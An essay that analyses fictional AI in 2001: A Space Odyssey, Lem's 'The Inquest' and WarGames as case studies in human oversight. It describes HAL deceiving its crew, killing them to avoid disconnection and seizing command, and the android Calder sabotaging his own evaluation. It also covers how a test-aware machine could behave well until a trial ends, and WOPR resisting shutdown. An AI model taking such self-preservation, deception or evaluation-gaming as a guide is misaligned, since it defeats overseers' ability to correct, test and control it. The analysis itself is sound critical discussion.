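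In Chapter 17, the men take alternate twelve-hour shifts, swapping rank as well as duties. Bowman checks the instruments, runs tests for faults, tours the ship and reports to Earth. In his free time he can play chess or checkers with HAL. HAL could win every game, but its programmers have set it to win only half, for the sake of morale, and the men pretend not to know.

On paper they are a good backup crew. The shift system keeps them both in training and contributes to a goal of "100 percent redundancy", in the engineering sense. Bowman also spends two hours a day with an electronic tutor, much of it on the ship's plans and circuit diagrams, a sensible precaution against the out-of-the-loop problem. This study works only partly. When HAL reports a faulty part in chapter 21, Bowman has forgotten that the part is outside the ship, and he points out that there are eight thousand subsystems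 aboard. But he has also learned to recognise every motor on *Discovery* by its sound, which later helps to save his life.

The men are also useful because Poole can go outside to make repairs and both of them can talk to the public. When the part needs replacing, Mission Control asks them to record a reassuring statement, because it will be more convincing in their words. Their position resembles that of the real astronauts who had fought for manual control of their capsules.

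The film shows much the same arrangement through long scenes of the astronauts jogging, eating and playing chess. Modemac's *Part 4*, a commentary on a personal website, calls them "little more than caretakers for Hal", which seems fair.

### The plan for an emergency

In the novel, Bowman's first official act each day is to move the Master Hibernation Timer forward by twelve hours. If the crew misses this twice in a row, HAL will assume that both men are incapacitated. The timer is similar to the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go, except that missing the resets gives the computer more power.

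Chapter 16 sets out what HAL would do in an emergency:

1. It signals the waking crew.
2. If nobody answers, it tries to wake the sleepers with electrical and chemical stimulation.
3. If they don't respond, it radios Earth for orders.
4. If Earth doesn't reply, it takes whatever measures it thinks necessary to protect the ship and continue the mission.

This is a reasonable plan for a ship so far from home. The first three steps are attempts to find a person who can take charge, and HAL takes command only if they all fail. The men back up HAL in the daily running of the ship, but HAL is the backup for captain.

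The plan has two weaknesses. HAL carries out every check itself, so if it reports that nobody answered, there may be no one left to contradict it. The last step also sets no limit on what HAL may do, and the crew can't judge whether an action serves the mission because they don't know what the mission is. Clarke writes in chapter 16 of the novel that HAL alone knows the real purpose, but in chapter 27 he writes that the three sleepers know it too. The film is consistent with chapter 16, since the official Heywood Floyd says in a recorded briefing near the end that only HAL has known.

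### A fault that nobody else can find

HAL predicts that the AE-35 unit, which keeps the main antenna pointed at Earth, will fail within 72 hours. An astronaut goes out in a one-man pod with mechanical arms and replaces the unit. The men then test the old unit and find nothing wrong with it. In the novel, it works even at twice its normal load.

Mission Control's own HAL 9000s, one in the film and two in the novel, indicate that HAL, the ship's computer, made a mistake. In the film, HAL blames human error, which it says has always been the cause of such things. In chapter 24 of the novel, it says the fault must be in the antenna system or in the men's "test procedures", because it is incapable of making an error. Bowman replies that a good record doesn't prove HAL is right this time.

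Vostok's designers also cited human error when they kept the controls away from cosmonauts, but HAL's case is weaker. The computers that disagree with it are the same model, so a flawless record for the series can't show which of them is right. If they all had the same information, at least one must be wrong. HAL could still be right if someone on Earth gave the other computers bad data, but it offers no evidence of this, and the unit has passed its tests.

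The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that HAL can't be infallible in an essay from the 1990s, which the MIT Press reissued as Dennett and Stork's *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). HAL stands for "heuristically programmed algorithmic computer". Heuristics are shortcuts that save time by leaving some possibilities unexamined, so a machine that uses them must sometimes be wrong. Dennett quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who said in the 1940s that a machine expected to be infallible can't also be intelligent. Even if HAL were extremely reliable, the crew would still need a way to deal with its mistakes.

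In the film, HAL itself proposes a good test, putting the old unit back to see whether it fails. Viewers never learn the result, because Poole dies outside the ship before he can reinstall it.

In the novel, by contrast, HAL predicts that the replacement unit will fail as well. Mission Control's chief programmer is on screen explaining how to disconnect HAL and run the ship from Earth when the antenna swings away from Earth. HAL announces that the unit has failed, as predicted. The men apologise, and HAL asks whether their confidence in it is fully restored.

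HAL has almost certainly moved the antenna. When Bowman tries to aim it by hand, a stray control signal keeps moving it off target, and the signal is gone after he disconnects HAL.

### Two versions of the takeover

The film's astronauts decide for themselves to disconnect HAL if its prediction proves wrong. They discuss this inside a pod, where HAL can't hear them, but it reads their lips through the window. The novel has a conversation over coffee instead of a secret meeting. Poole tells Bowman that there may be "a slight case of hypochondria aboard", and lowers his voice, although both men know that HAL can hear every word.

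HAL kills Poole by driving Poole's pod at him while he is working outside. In the novel, Poole has given HAL control of the pod as a standard safety precaution, so HAL can bring it to him if his line breaks.

After this the novel and the film differ. In chapter 26 of the novel, Bowman is under standing orders to wake a replacement for Poole. He decides to wake all three sleepers and asks HAL for manual control of the hibernation system. HAL suggests that he and Bowman can manage very well alone. Bowman thinks this is the "first hint of mutiny", because HAL knows the orders and is proposing to ignore them.

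Bowman insists, and HAL tells him that he sounds upset and should take a stress pill. When Bowman makes it a direct order, HAL quotes special subroutine C1435-dash-4: "When the crew are dead or incapacitated, the onboard computer must assume control." HAL says Bowman is in no condition to use his authority intelligently, so it must overrule him.

Bowman threatens to disconnect HAL, and it gives in at once. "You're certainly the boss," it says, and the hibernation controls switch to manual. As he starts to wake the first sleeper, he hears the distant motor of the airlock doors, which HAL is opening to let the air out of the ship. Bowman reaches an emergency shelter with its own oxygen supply and a spacesuit, but the three sleepers die.

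Bowman gets the override he asked for, and it works, but it doesn't help him because HAL still controls the doors. Safety devices were supposed to stop both airlock doors from opening together. Bowman remembers one of the ship's designers saying that a system can be proof against accident and stupidity, but not against deliberate malice.

Bowman takes a second pod to recover Poole's body and leaves his helmet behind. While he is away, HAL shuts off the sleepers' life support. When he returns, HAL won't let him in. In a University of Illinois transcript of the scene, HAL explains, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." It adds that it knows the men were planning to disconnect it and that it can't allow that either. Bowman gets in through the emergency airlock without his helmet.

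The two HALs therefore claim authority on different grounds. The novel's HAL relies on a rule that its makers gave it, while the film's HAL mentions no rule and appeals to the importance of the mission and, almost immediately afterward, to its own survival.

### Disconnecting HAL

In chapter 28 of the novel, Bowman can't simply cut HAL's power, because HAL has six separate power supplies and a nuclear one as a last reserve, and cutting them all would disable the ship. He goes to the room that houses HAL's memory and removes the blocks that support its higher thinking, leaving the automatic systems running. The door to the room has three official seals but no lock. His instructors had discussed the procedure with him, though none expected anyone to use it.

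Kirk's crew failed to stop M-5 physically, and Kirk then talked it into shutting down. On *Discovery*, HAL tries to talk Bowman out of shutting it down. HAL says that it still has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission, and in the film it also says that it is afraid. Bowman continues disconnecting it, and HAL sings "Daisy Bell" as its mind fails.

Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*, a feature on his archive, quotes a draft scene in which a second HAL tells Bowman to ignore the first one's pleas because it has become "dangerously unreliable". Dropping the second HAL was a good decision, because Bowman has to rely on his own judgement instead of again being a caretaker who follows a machine's advice.

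*Discovery* runs surprisingly well without HAL. According to Chapter 31, the temperature and pressure controls were largely automatic and had seldom needed HAL's attention. HAL, like the crew, had been a caretaker for these systems. Controllers on Earth take over many of its higher duties despite the radio delay.

### Why does HAL kill?

Mission Control first suspects an ordinary malfunction. That would explain the false alarm about the antenna unit, and in the novel the controllers have noticed several other small irregularities. But it doesn't explain well why HAL waits until Poole is outside the ship to kill him, or why, in the novel, it pretends to surrender before opening the airlock. A fault might have changed HAL's goals without damaging its ability to pursue them, but we would still need to know what the new goal was.

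Fear of disconnection can explain HAL's killings, but not the mistaken fault report that made people want to disconnect it. In both the film and the novel, HAL reports the fault before anyone has threatened it. The film's HAL later says that it won't allow the men to disconnect it. (Some AI developers now worry about what language models learn from such scenes in their training text.) The novel adds a reason for HAL's fear. HAL has never slept, so it doesn't know that it could wake up again, and it takes disconnection to mean death.

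In chapter 27, Clarke traces HAL's mistake to an order to keep a secret from Poole and Bowman, the two people it worked with every day. The mission's planners gave the order because the two men would be on television constantly in the first weeks, and a secret of that size would show in their voices. HAL's makers had designed it to carry out its program, and even hiding the truth gave it a feeling like guilt. It could keep the secret, but the strain made it unreliable. It also began to resent the radio link because the controllers used it to monitor HAL's performance.

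The novel combines all three explanations. The secret causes the errors, the errors lead to the threat of disconnection, and the threat leads to the killings. This account is the most complete available, and it fits the order of events.

Clarke revised the explanation of HAL's actions in his sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL's teacher, Dr Chandra, concludes that the people who ordered HAL to conceal the mission's purpose had put it in an impossible position, because its basic purpose was to process information without distortion or concealment. He treats the false alarm as HAL's first attempt to break contact with Earth, and guesses that HAL then saw killing the crew as its only way out. In this version, fear of death explains less of HAL's behavior. But Clarke wrote the sequel fourteen years after the film, so it is better evidence of how he came to see HAL than of what Kubrick meant.

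### What the film shows about the secret

No one in the film says that secrecy drove HAL mad, but the film includes most of the evidence for that explanation. HAL tells a television interviewer that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake or distorted information, although it is already deceiving the crew. Later it tells Bowman that it can't shake off the suspicion that there are "some extremely odd things about this mission". Bowman guesses that HAL is working on its report about the crew's psychology. HAL agrees, and a moment later announces the fault in the AE-35 unit.

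In one reading of this scene, HAL is testing whether Bowman has guessed the secret, or even hoping he has, and begins to break down when he doesn't respond. Floyd's recording confirms that HAL was hiding something. But a viewer could also believe HAL and see a routine psychological test followed by a coincidence. Clarke's explanation is a reasonable inference from the film, though not the only one.

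HAL lies much more directly in an early screenplay, Script Savant's *2001* (1965), a draft dated November and December of that year. In it, Poole complains that the payroll office is still paying him and Bowman at their old grade, although the three sleeping astronauts have had their promotions processed. The office thinks this may be because the two groups trained at different centres. That reminds Poole of a rumour that the sleepers know something about the mission that he and Bowman don't.

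Bowman suggests asking HAL. He thinks the agency could conceivably keep something from him and Poole, but never from HAL. He is right, but forgets that the agency could also order HAL not to tell them. HAL at first avoids the question by saying it can't answer without knowing everything they all know. Poole then asks HAL whether each of a series of statements is true. One is that the mission has no purpose beyond continuing the space programme and learning about the planets. "That's true," says HAL, and adds that it hopes it has been of some help.

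The HAL of the draft lies without any sign of strain, and so is hard to reconcile with the HAL of the novel. The draft also tells us little about the HAL of the finished film, because Kubrick and the actors largely devised the dialogue aboard *Discovery* on set, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. It does show that the hidden order was part of the story by the end of 1965, and that the writers had thought about how it would affect the crew's trust in the computer.

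The secret also made the men worse backups. They studied the ship's circuits for hours every day, but nobody had told them about the hidden order. In the novel, Mission Control tells them that HAL has a "programming conflict" but doesn't say what it is. If they had known about the order, they might have guessed why HAL was behaving strangely, and Bowman might have suspected sooner that Poole's death was not an accident.

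### Is HAL guilty of murder?

Dennett treats HAL as a defendant. He starts from the legal idea of *mens rea*, or "guilty mind", which requires a purpose, a belief or negligence. It doesn't require remorse or any other feeling, so a lack of feelings wouldn't by itself clear HAL of blame.

Dennett thinks simpler computers already meet part of this standard. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, behaved as if it had beliefs and desires about the board. For moral responsibility he also requires *higher-order intentionality*, meaning beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires. Deep Blue had almost none, but HAL appears to have plenty, because when it says it can't rid itself of a suspicion, it is describing its own thoughts. An agent that can do this can also deceive itself and other people.

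If HAL can be responsible, it can also have an excuse. Dennett considers three:

- **Insanity.** HAL has something very like emotions, and the stress of the mission may have unbalanced them. A person in that state would bear less responsibility.
- **Brainwashing.** Here the test is whether HAL can still think for itself, which means responding to reasons and new evidence. Dennett finds little sign that it can't, apart from its one mistake.
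- **Duress.** People who kill in self-defence are rational, and we excuse them because they had an overwhelming reason. HAL believed that it was about to die.

Dennett may be too quick to dismiss the second excuse. Besides making a mistake, HAL ignores the test results and its twins' verdict, and insists that it can't be wrong. Evidence no longer seems to change its mind, at least about its own reliability.

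Dennett takes duress most seriously as a defense for HAL. In his view, Bowman commits assault rather than murder when he disconnects HAL, because the memory blocks he removes stay intact and can be put back. (In *2010*, Chandra does revive HAL.) HAL may not have known he could be revived, in which case Dennett suggests blaming the trainers who never explained it.

Self-defence is a decent justification for HAL's resistance to Bowman, but a much weaker one for the other deaths. The three sleeping crew members had threatened nobody, and they never wake in the film. HAL may have feared that they would side with Bowman once awake, but self-defence doesn't normally cover killing people because they might help an opponent later.

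Dennett ends with a possible defence of HAL. HAL may have believed that disconnecting it would ruin the mission and that the mission mattered more than anything else. A person with those beliefs might have acted as HAL did. Dennett asks readers to put themselves in that position and doesn't give a verdict.

In the novel, the sleepers are *Discovery*'s "real payload", the team specially trained to investigate whatever is waiting at Saturn. HAL knows this and kills them anyway. Floyd later tells Bowman that he must do their work without them, and Bowman, whom HAL had judged unfit to command, completes the voyage. So HAL does the mission more harm than anyone else aboard. Either it badly misjudges what the mission needs, or the mission is not its main reason for killing them.

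### Did HAL seize power or receive it?

The novel gives HAL a real legal argument for taking over the mission. Its makers wrote a rule that puts the computer in control when the crew are dead or incapacitated, and they told it to continue the mission by whatever means it thought necessary. They also trusted it with a secret that they kept from the captain, which HAL could fairly take as a sign that they valued its judgement more than his. In chapter 27, Clarke writes that HAL intends to follow its orders for "the ultimate emergency" and continue alone, so it apparently doesn't see itself as a rebel.

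None of the rule's conditions had been met when HAL invoked it. The timer and the signals both test whether anyone is responding, and Bowman was standing in front of HAL giving it orders. HAL replaced that test with a vaguer one, whether Bowman was fit to use his authority intelligently, only after he had asked for something it didn't want to give. Anyone whose colleague has just died will sound upset, so on HAL's reading the rule would remove a captain in almost any real emergency.

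HAL then created the conditions for taking command. Under the plan, it was supposed to wake the sleepers, but it killed them while Bowman was trying to wake them. It was also supposed to ask Earth for orders, but Earth had already begun sending orders to disconnect HAL, and the antenna lost contact before the message was finished. If HAL had killed Bowman too, every check in the plan would have come back negative, and HAL could have reported truthfully that nobody was left to take command.

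That is usurpation, even though HAL used its emergency powers to do it. The film's HAL has a weaker justification, because it decides that the mission matters more than the captain and locks him out without claiming that anyone gave it the right to.

The planners still deserve much of the blame. They could have let Earth operate the timer, or given the crew a door that HAL couldn't open. They could also have told Bowman the secret and asked him to be careful on television. Instead they trusted one machine with the secret, the life support, the airlocks and the job of deciding whether the captain was still fit to command. In chapter 30, after Bowman restores contact with Earth, Floyd congratulates him on his handling of an "unforeseen emergency". Floyd says the agency believes it knows why HAL broke down, but they can discuss it later because it is no longer a critical problem.

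## "The Inquest" (1968): Stanisław Lem's trial of android crews

Unlike Bowman and Poole, the commander in Stanisław Lem's story "The Inquest" knows from the start that his employer is keeping a secret from him. A space corporation hires him to fly to Saturn with a crew of people and androids, robots that look just like people, and won't tell him which are which. He has to judge how good each crew member is, and his verdict will help decide whether androids should replace human crews.

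Lem was for a time Poland's best-selling writer, and he was even more popular in the Soviet Union. The story came out in 1968 in a collection about a spaceman called Pirx. Its Polish title, "Rozprawa", can mean a court hearing or a treatise. The English translation appeared in 1982 in *More Tales of Pirx the Pilot*. Pirx starts the series as a cadet and ends it as a commander. He is modest and sensible, and he tends to solve problems that teams of specialists could not solve.

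The literary scholar Dominika Oramus has written about Lem's robots twice. In *The Uncanny Robots of Pilot Pirx* (2016), she notes that Lem avoids the word "android" and calls the machines "nonlinears". He uses the same term in "The Accident", another Pirx story, for a robot whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

### Why nobody tells Pirx who is who

The secrecy is a sensible guard against bias. An examiner who knows which crew members are machines may mark them down out of prejudice or to protect other pilots' jobs. Pirx might instead be too generous. In "The Accident" he likes the robot, Aniel, better than his quarrelsome human colleagues, and he daydreams about a robot revolt in which he takes the robots' side.

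The androids' makers have a less respectable reason for the disguise. They expect nonlinears to pilot passenger ships, and customers will accept them only if they look human. Pirx finds this distasteful. He blames any faults in the androids on their makers, and thinks he would hate his creators if he were an android.

Kirkus Reviews called the story "a choppy and overinvolved Turing test". In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the questioner can't tell them apart. Pirx does try to identify the androids, and Oramus (2006), in *Czy androidy marzą o pilocie Pirxie?* ("Do Androids Dream of Pilot Pirx?"), says that he fails at first. But the corporation needs to know whether an android can do an astronaut's job, and passing perfectly as human is no evidence that it can, or that anyone can trust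 it with a ship.

### A candidate who sets his own exam

Pirx does not know which members of his crew are androids. The androids know what they are and that he is judging them, and at least one of them cares a great deal about the result. The flight therefore lacks a safeguard of double-blind drug trials, in which neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them know who has received the drug.

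The android pilot, Calder, plans to cause an accident that will kill all the people aboard but leave the androids able to save the ship. The corporation would then conclude that it can't do without androids in space.

He already has a pilot's job, so unlike Cutie or HAL, he doesn't need to lock anyone out of a control room. He wants an emergency to show that people are useless in a crisis. In effect, he wants to be the ship's backup, the crew member who can still act when everyone else is dead.

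If the plan had worked, investigators would have found a damaged ship, a dead human crew and an android pilot who had brought the ship home. A real accident in which the androids had behaved heroically would have left much the same evidence. Unless the investigators could discover what had caused the emergency, they would have had good reason to draw the wrong conclusion from the trial.

In a better trial, the corporation, not the candidates, would choose and stage the emergencies, and it would keep records that no crew member could alter. M-5's war games had that advantage, at least until M-5 began attacking the other ships for real. One flight is also too few, especially since the androids aboard turn out to have very different characters.

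Even in a well-run trial, an android that knows it is being tested can behave well until the trial ends. Calder could probably have earned a good report just by flying competently, and Pirx would have learned little about what the android would do later, with passengers aboard and no examiner. Calder gives himself away because he isn't content to pass. A more patient android with the same aims would have gone undetected on this flight, and would be more dangerous.

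Calder also gives away his opinions in an anonymous letter to Pirx, which is full of contempt for human beings and the irrationality they have inherited from their animal past. This is a foolish thing for a machine to write when its future depends on a favourable report. Oramus treats the letter as proof that the nonlinears are proud of their superiority.

### The order that never comes

The crisis comes as the ship flies through Saturn's rings. Calder has arranged the danger, and his plan depends mainly on an order from Pirx. At the worst moment, Pirx says nothing because he doesn't know what to say.

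Calder then has to improvise, which he is bad at. He makes a series of mistakes that destroy him, and the human pilots fly the ship home.

Calder, the android pilot and saboteur, most likely waited for an order so that an inquiry would find that a human commander had made the fatal decision and that a machine had merely obeyed. If he had acted without one, the disaster would have been his own doing, which is the opposite of what he wanted to show.

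Calder's mistake was to plan for what Pirx would decide and not for the chance that he wouldn't decide at all. According to Oramus, people seem schizophrenic to the nonlinears because a person can pursue several contradictory aims at once, sometimes without knowing it. Someone in that state may well freeze. Calder had noticed this trait and despised it, but he seems to have seen it only as a reason people do their jobs badly, and so missed that it also made them hard to predict.

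Pirx kept quiet because he was at a loss. A commander who suspected a trap might have done the same on purpose, to see what his pilot would do.

### Weakness as a safeguard

Lem's defence of human crews is unusual. Spock and McCoy appealed to loyalty and compassion, whereas Lem grants that the androids are stronger and cleverer, then has a human failing save the ship. Pirx, whom Vostok's designers would have called the weak link, defeats the machine by hesitating.

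The critic Darko Suvin finds a similar idea throughout Lem's work. As Oramus summarises him, Lem keeps suggesting that nobody can program a human being, even in an age of cybernetics and political absolutism, because a moment of indeterminacy and improvisation always arrives. The claim that humans can't be programmed fits "The Inquest" well, since Calder tries to use Pirx as a component and Pirx doesn't respond. The claim about improvisation fits less well, because Calder, the android, is the one who has to improvise.

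Lem's point is strongest as a claim about sabotage. Anyone who wants to misuse a system has to predict how its parts will behave, so an unpredictable part makes misuse harder. Security guards vary their rounds for the same reason. A commander who gives the textbook order in every emergency is useful to his crew, but an enemy who knows the textbook can predict his orders and exploit them.

But this is an argument for unpredictability, and people aren't the only source of that. Guards can choose their rounds by rolling dice, and a ship's designers could make a computer vary its responses at random. They could also use a more conventional safeguard, such as requiring two officers to approve any dangerous manoeuvre. So Calder's defeat may show that the ship needed something he couldn't predict, but not that it had to be a person.

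### Luck or intuition?

The obvious objection is that Pirx got lucky. The critic Jerzy Jarzębski, whom Oramus quotes, says "all of his successes are based on chance", but adds that Pirx has extraordinary intuition. Most critics have focused on this intuition, which they see as an inheritance from our animal ancestors that saves Pirx when logic fails.

The difference between intuition and luck matters when deciding who should fly spaceships. Intuition is a skill, so a pilot who has it should do well again in the next crisis, while a lucky pilot may not. In some of the other stories Pirx shows skill by imagining himself in a robot's place and working out what it will do. He has no such insight at the decisive moment of "The Inquest", and his silence helps him only because of what Calder happens to need.

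In most emergencies the pilot is honest and needs an answer. Suppose that a commander who stays silent loses the ship in one real accident out of ten, while one who gives prompt orders always saves it. Suppose also that when a saboteur like Calder is at the controls, silence always saves the ship and an order always loses it. With these invented figures, silence is the better policy only if more than one emergency in eleven is sabotage, a much higher rate than real crews would hope for.

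Hesitation saves Pirx in "The Inquest", but it has the opposite effect in "The Hunt", another story in the series. A meteor damages the brain of the Setaur, a mining robot on the Moon, and it starts attacking anything that moves. Pirx joins the party sent to destroy it. At the end the Setaur hesitates, apparently because it takes Pirx for an ally, and the hesitation gets it killed. Pirx finds the pause so human that he feels a lump in his throat.

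Jarzębski explains Calder's defeat differently. In his view, the robots in these stories fail because their makers have passed on human faults. Aniel dies trying to climb a difficult rock face, apparently to test himself. Calder has a perfect intellect but also human pride and contempt. These faults would explain the letter, and perhaps also why he never planned for a silent commander, since people seldom study those they look down on. Jarzębski's explanation also weakens the case for human crews, because a humbler machine might not have these faults.

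Burns, the second android in the crew, knows that nonlinears like himself lack intuition and considers this a handicap. Oramus credits Burns's humility with helping Pirx defeat Calder. Culture.pl's *Tales of Pirx the Pilot* says that Calder's plan fails only because of Pirx's indecision, an explanation that omits Burns's part. In her earlier essay, Oramus says Pirx proves that the weaker and slower human being is superior, which seems too strong because one of the androids helped him win.

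Burns also makes the corporation's question look badly framed. The corporation wants one verdict on whether androids are fit to fly, but one of these androids tries to murder the crew and another helps the commander. If androids differ in character as much as people do, the corporation could learn little about other androids from a good report on Burns, and will have to assess each one separately, as it presumably does with human pilots.

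The story does support the narrower conclusion that Pirx's silence reveals how Calder behaves when events depart from his plan. That is worth knowing about any pilot, but an examiner could learn it much more safely in a simulator, by giving the candidate a commander who doesn't answer.

### Poland and America in 1968

Lem gave his machine a body and a place in the crew, whereas the American works of that year put a computer in charge of the ship, where nobody aboard could mistake it for a colleague. In this respect "The Inquest" is closer to another American work of 1968, Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, which Oramus compares with Lem's stories. Dick's hero, Rick Deckard, hunts down androids who have escaped to Earth. He pities them until an affair with one, Rachael Rosen, convinces him that they can't feel anything. Pirx also finds the nonlinears cold, but he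 asks whether that is their fault.

Lem had come to science fiction partly because of censorship. In 1948 he began a realistic novel set in a psychiatric hospital under the German occupation. The communist authorities found it unacceptable, and he had to add two volumes in which the characters live happily under communism. He hated the resulting trilogy, which came out in 1955. Afterwards he gave up realist fiction for science fiction, which critics were ignoring.

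By 1968 Lem was close to the height of his popularity, and in the story a corporation, not a state, sets up the test. These facts count against reading the silent Pirx as a citizen who refuses the part the authorities have written for him, though the history above and Suvin's remark about political absolutism might suggest that reading. Oramus places the robots in a much older European tradition of living statues and dolls, which runs from Ovid to Sigmund Freud's essay on the uncanny.

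### The film

The Polish director Marek Piestrak filmed the story as a co-production between Poland and Soviet Estonia. The film came out in 1979, though Culture.pl dates it to 1978. The Estonian composer Arvo Pärt wrote part of the music. The Polish title, *Test pilota Pirxa*, means "Pilot Pirx's Test", and the English title is *Inquest of Pilot Pirx*.

In Culture.pl's summary, Pirx has to work out who is an android as well as how well each crew member performs. The android is a "mechanical usurper" who openly wants to rule the world. This ambition goes well beyond proving that spaceships need androids, and it makes Pirx's job easier, because he could probably reject a pilot who announced it without a flight to Saturn.

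## "WarGames" (1983): missile crews replaced by a computer

*WarGames* is an American film that opened on 3 June 1983. In it, the Air Force tests its own officers, unlike the corporation in "The Inquest", which tests androids before trusting them with its ships. So many officers fail that officials give their job to a computer. They make this decision before the film introduces David Lightman, the teenage hacker people mostly remember it for.

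### The officers who don't turn their keys

The film opens in a snowstorm. Two officers enter a farmhouse that conceals a missile control centre and seal themselves in behind a steel door. A warning light comes on and goes off when they tap it. Then a launch order arrives. Each man has a key, and they have to turn them together. The senior officer takes his hand off his key and whispers that he is sorry, while his deputy points a gun at him and shouts at him to turn it.

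In *Is this a game, or is it real?*, the scholar Naomi Mandel notes that the senior man suggested tapping the light. She thinks he is slower to trust the equipment because he knows that machines fail.

The launch order was a drill, though the crews didn't know it. According to Free Press Houston's *War Games* (2007), 22 per cent of them failed to launch. This defect is less dangerous than the film's officials think, because the arsenal has more than a thousand missiles. If the refusals were spread evenly, about 780 would still have taken off. An enemy planning an attack couldn't count on surviving that, or know in advance which crews would refuse.

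The test also showed that 78 per cent of crews would fire nuclear weapons when nobody had attacked. The crews thought the order was genuine, and it isn't their job to judge whether an attack is real. But the rest of the plot shows how a false alarm could lead to a genuine order, so the result should worry the officials more than it does.

### The engineer and the general

John McKittrick is the computer specialist at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. He says the officers failed because "they knew what it meant to turn the key". He wants to take people "out of the loop" and replace them with WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), a computer that fights simulated world wars all day, counts the dead and looks for ways to "improve the score".

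Under McKittrick's plan, the President decides whether to launch and the computer carries out the decision. But when McKittrick complains about men who won't turn their keys when the computers tell them to, General Jack Beringer corrects him, saying that the President is the one who tells them to. McKittrick answers that the President would probably follow the computer's plan anyway. The President would have only minutes to decide whether to approve it.

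Beringer says that he sleeps well knowing there are men in the silos. The writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, based Beringer on the real commander of NORAD, General James Hartinger. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*, Lasker recalls Hartinger complaining to them that the Defense Department kept trying to "get humans out of the loop" to save time, and adding that there had been false alarms and that he slept well knowing he was in charge.

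McKittrick worries that crews won't carry out a justified launch order, while Beringer worries that a machine will launch when it shouldn't. Keeping crews who might refuse makes a failure to launch more likely and a mistaken launch less likely. Beringer has the better case. Retaliation can't save the people an attack has already killed, so it is mainly useful as a deterrent, and a force that is 78 per cent reliable should still deter an attack. A mistaken launch would start the war that the missiles are meant to prevent.

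COVE's short commentary *John Badham, Dir., War Games (1983)* describes the film as a story of both human and machine error. But the silo officer's refusal would have been an error only if the order had been justified.

### A game and a war

David is looking for unreleased computer games, so he has his computer dial one telephone number after another to find other computers. One that answers is WOPR. He gets in by guessing "Joshua", a password that WOPR's designer, Stephen Falken, left behind. Joshua was the name of Falken's dead son. David picks Global Thermonuclear War from a list of games. The simulated Soviet attack appears on NORAD's screens, and the officers there think it is real.

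David later finds that WOPR has carried on without him. In the dialogue that Movie Mistakes quotes, the computer expects to release its missiles in 28 hours and offers to show him "projected kill ratios". He asks whether this is a game or real, and it replies, "What's the difference?"

WOPR mistakenly treats a real war as a game, and the officers have mistaken its simulation for a Soviet attack. The officers' error had happened at the real NORAD on 9 November 1979, when a training scenario got into the live warning system and screens showed a large Soviet missile attack.

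WOPR calculates its moves the same way whether or not anyone will die. This is harmless while the results go only to a screen, but it becomes dangerous when officials connect the computer to the silos. Cutie, in "Reason", doesn't believe in Earth, but keeping its dials level happens to protect people there.

Falken persuades General Beringer that the missiles on the screens are "phantoms", and Beringer decides to wait instead of striking back. The screens show the missiles landing, but bases that should have been destroyed report that they are fine. Much like the officer in the silo, Beringer holds back from a launch because he doubts what the machines show.

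### Why nobody can unplug it

WOPR is still trying to finish the game. It locks the staff out and tries launch codes until it finds the right one. Beringer wants to unplug it, but in the exchange transcribed in Box Office Bounties 1983's *WarGames* (2014), McKittrick explains that the system would treat a shutdown as the destruction of NORAD, and the computers in the silos would carry out their last instructions and launch. There are too many missiles to disarm in the 5.3 minutes left, and Beringer criticizes McKittrick's new defense system.

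The design makes sense because an enemy would have a strong reason to strike NORAD first if destroying it also disabled the missiles. Engineers call such a system *fail-deadly* because it attacks when it loses contact, whereas a *fail-safe* system stops.

With officers in the silos, losing contact with NORAD would have been much less dangerous, because they could have waited and tried to find out what had happened. Without them, shutting WOPR down would trigger a launch. M-5 and HAL had to resist being turned off, but WOPR doesn't need to, because its designers have made it too dangerous to try. Deja Reviewer's *General Beringer Shows How to Trade Insults Like a Boss* (2020) takes the crisis as proof that the general was right all along. He was right to distrust the machine, but he doesn't seem to have foreseen this problem, since his first idea is to unplug it.

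### Noughts and crosses

David gets WOPR to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) against itself. A computer can work through every possible game, because there are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares. If neither side makes a mistake, the result is always a draw. After a run of draws, WOPR goes through its plans for nuclear war and finds no winner there either. It concludes that "the only winning move is not to play" and offers a game of chess instead.

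Purdue cyberTAP's *war games and grim warnings* objects that a real computer would pick a winner by comparing deaths or economic damage. That depends on how its designers programmed it to keep score. Suppose a war kills 100 million people on one side and 150 million on the other. A program that scores the difference in deaths will count that as a win for the first side. One that counts only its own side's dead will rank no war as the best outcome, as WOPR does.

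WOPR can't learn from noughts and crosses which score to use for a nuclear war, and that was a political question at the time. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed a directive, PD-59, which newspapers reported as a plan for a nuclear war that the United States could win. Mandel thinks the film alludes to that debate when Falken complains that the people in the war room believe in "acceptable losses".

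WOPR's conclusion also defeats officials' purpose in installing it. They replaced officers who might refuse to launch with a computer that has decided never to play, and so won't retaliate either. Unlike the officer in the silo, who refuses because he knows what turning the key would do, WOPR refuses because it can't find a way to win. It would presumably have launched if it had found one.

### Reagan's question

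Lasker's parents were friends of Ronald and Nancy Reagan, and he arranged for the Reagans to see the film. They watched it at Camp David on 4 June, the day after it opened. The best-known account of what followed is the journalist Fred Kaplan's *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016). Kaplan writes that the following Wednesday, during a White House meeting on arms talks, Reagan put down his notes and described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey replied a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think."

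Kaplan bases this on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. Others confirm part of it. The Washington Post reporter Lou Cannon, cited in Wired's *WarGames* (2008), an oral history of the film, wrote that Reagan retold the plot to members of Congress and that one of them warned him not to give away the ending. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who had watched the film with the Reagans, also says that the President brought it up with congressmen.

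The question to Vessey has less support, and it doesn't appear in Wired's summary of Cannon's account. Weinberg told MEL Magazine that it was Nancy Reagan who asked, as soon as the film ended, "Could that really happen?" Both stories may be true, since the President could have repeated his wife's question. But the witnesses were recalling conversations from decades earlier, so the exact words are uncertain.

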